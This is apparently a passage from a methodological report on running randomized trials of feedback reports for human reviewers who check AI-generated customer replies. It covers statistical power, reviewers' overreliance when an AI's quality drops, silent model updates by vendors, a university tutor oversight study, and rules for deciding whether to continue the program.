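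| 60 reviewers per arm across three companies, 60 seeded errors each | 82% |
| Crossover with 40 reviewers, 20 seeded errors in each period | 79% |

These calculations assume that only the feedback changes a reviewer's underlying skill and that no effects carry over from one period of the crossover to the next, so real trials would do somewhat worse.

### Feedback or nothing

For decades, most clinical researchers tested whether feedback was better than no feedback, and they continued long after pooled results had settled the question. They learned much less about which kind of feedback to give. The analysis by Ivers and colleagues included 32 trials from after 2002. A supervisor or respected colleague delivered the feedback in only six of them, and none combined an explicit goal with an action plan, although earlier trials had suggested that both were useful.

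Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues (2019), in *Reinvigorating stagnant science*, propose implementation laboratories as a remedy. In these, an organization that already sends feedback to many professionals works with researchers to compare versions of it in randomized trials as part of its routine work. The two transfusion trials inside Britain's national audit worked this way. In another article, Ivers and colleagues point out that such trials cost little where the data already exist, and that managers may welcome them because every professional gets some form of feedback.

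After one comparison, the better version becomes the standard, and the next trial tests another change against it, so that the gains can add up. *What is the role of randomised trials in implementation science?* calls this "radical incrementalism" and suggests borrowing the master protocol from cancer research, a single standing design that can test several ideas in turn without starting each trial from scratch. Grimshaw and colleagues also describe an international "meta-laboratory" to share results between programs and coordinate their research.

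Two versions of a report probably differ less in their effects than a report and no report, so comparing versions requires many reviewers. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 76% and 78% would require about 6,900 independent results in each arm. With an ICC of 0.05 and 60 seeded errors per reviewer, that would take roughly 455 reviewers per arm, or fewer with baseline adjustment. A platform with thousands of raters could run such a laboratory, but a company with 40 reviewers could not alone. The company could still compare versions by how often reviewers open the customer's order, which it can measure on every refund reply, and check the catch rate later.

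Comparing two versions of feedback also can't show that either one works. In Roos-Blom and colleagues' trial, intensive care units improved even without the toolbox, but all of them received feedback, so they might have improved without feedback too. Kypri (2020) makes the same point in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials* about a trial of two kinds of counseling on a Swedish alcohol helpline. People often seek help when they are at their worst and would have improved without it, so similar progress in both groups is not evidence that both treatments worked.

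The first few trials of feedback for people who check AI outputs should therefore include a group that gets no feedback. If those trials agree that feedback helps, researchers should then compare different versions of it instead of spending another 20 years confirming the first result.

### When the AI changes

A trial's result can go out of date. The effect of the Ontario letters faded within a year, and the AI that reviewers check also changes. Liu's strongest evidence comes from an older chess experiment by Chong and colleagues. Participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's quality dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 moves.

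| Moves | Share of final choices that were good |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20, with good advice | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25, with bad advice | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30, with bad advice | 32.8% |

The moves participants chose before seeing the advice hardly changed in quality, so the collapse came from following the AI. Participants had begun to adjust by the end, but of those whose baseline was high enough to analyze, only about 8% got back to 90% of it. The drop was far larger than most companies will see, and participants had only ten moves to recover. Still, the experiment is a warning that people can carry habits they learned with a good AI to a worse one.

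Asking reviewers whether a new model seems less reliable would not be enough. When students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment did not learn the right answers, they relied on a bad chatbot as much as a good one, although their opinions of the two differed somewhat. Making people better judges of their own performance is not enough either. Liu also reanalyzed a study in which a tutorial reduced errors in self-assessment among people who had misjudged themselves, but the tutorial made no detectable difference to how often participants got the right answer when the AI was wrong (−1.4 points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

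The company should therefore measure the catch rate again after a change of model. If 40 reviewers each receive 20 seeded errors in a month, the company can detect a fall of about six percentage points fairly reliably, because it can compare the same people before and after. Some of the seeded errors should come from the set used before the change, to show whether the reviewers have changed. Others should copy the new model's mistakes, which may be harder to spot. If the new model makes fewer errors, that can make reviewers more reluctant to flag anything.

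The company may not know when the AI has changed. Zhang and Esposito found that their interviewing agent's reliability shifted even between recorded updates, and they note that a vendor can alter a model without changing its name. They estimated that an evaluation of the agent lost much of its value after about five weeks, though the estimate is imprecise. If something similar is true of customer replies, the AI will change at least once during a three-month trial. In a randomized trial, the change affects both groups at the same time, so the comparison remains fair. A before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the change.

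### Three months of oversight work

Overseers can change during a program too. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor read at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant every week and commented on how the AI should have behaved.

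The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they talked about it less and less in their weekly meetings. They did not know whether their comments changed anything, and the researchers used the comments to revise the AI's instructions only once, in week 9. The tutors also had no agreed standard. One realized that they had objected to something in one conversation and then taken the opposite view in another. Without an agreed definition of an error, nobody can calculate what share of errors the tutors caught.

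That revision was one of six changes the researchers made at the same time. Another was an inbox where tutors received comments on their own feedback to the AI. One tutor valued the inbox but wanted comments more often and in real time. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher. But the study only compared eight people before and after the changes, over about three weeks, and did not measure how many faults they caught, so it can't show that the inbox made them better overseers. It is more useful for suggesting what to watch for. Reviewers may lose interest within months, and a report on what happened to the errors they flagged could help prevent that.

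### Keeping, changing or stopping the program

The company should decide before the trial what result would justify the time spent. Reading 800 seeded errors a month takes about 27 hours at two minutes each, and a 15-minute conversation with each reviewer takes another ten hours. If the feedback produced a gain of six points, reviewers would stop 12 more errors a month, which is about three hours of work per error. A gain of three points would take about six hours per error, and the company might decide that anything smaller does not justify the time.

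It should also fix the end date in advance. If a manager checks the results five times and stops at the first significant one, the chance of concluding that a useless report works rises from 5% to about 14%.

The table applies these rules to four possible results of the trial with baseline adjustment, in which the confidence interval extends about 4.6 points on either side of the estimate.

| Gain in catch rate (95% confidence interval) | False-alarm rate | Decision |
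|---|---|---|
| 6 points (1.4 to 10.6) | Still about 10% | Keep the reports |
| 6 points (1.4 to 10.6) | Up from 10% to 14% | Change them, because reviewers are flagging more without judging better |
| 1 point (−3.6 to 5.6) | Still about 10% | Extend the trial or test a stronger version |
| −2 points (−6.6 to 2.6) | Still about 10% | Stop, because a gain of three points is unlikely |

In the third row, the interval still includes a useful gain, so the trial has not shown that the reports fail. A larger trial can settle whether they work. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomized trial of 1,525 American prescribers who supplied, on average, about five times as many addictive drugs as their peers. Half got a letter from Medicare, the public insurance program, that compared them with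 those peers. The letters had no detectable effect over the next 90 days, and the trial was large enough to rule out a reduction in prescribing of more than 1.4%. The full evaluation took less than a year, and Medicare used the result to redesign the letters and test new versions.

Before changing a report that did not work, the company should check whether reviewers opened it and followed its advice, because a report that nobody read needs a different fix from one that gave bad advice.

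A program that passes its trial still needs checking. Once a year, the company could randomly choose half of its reviewers to stop getting reports for three months. If their catch rate doesn't fall, the company can send reports less often.

The company should also stop the reports if nobody can act on the results. Zhang and Esposito show with a simple model that evaluating an AI agent has no value if the firm would make the same repairs whatever it found. Similarly, repeatedly reporting that reviewers miss errors because they lack time is useless if no manager will shorten the queue. The company should keep seeding errors even after it stops the reports, because it still needs to know how many faulty replies get through.
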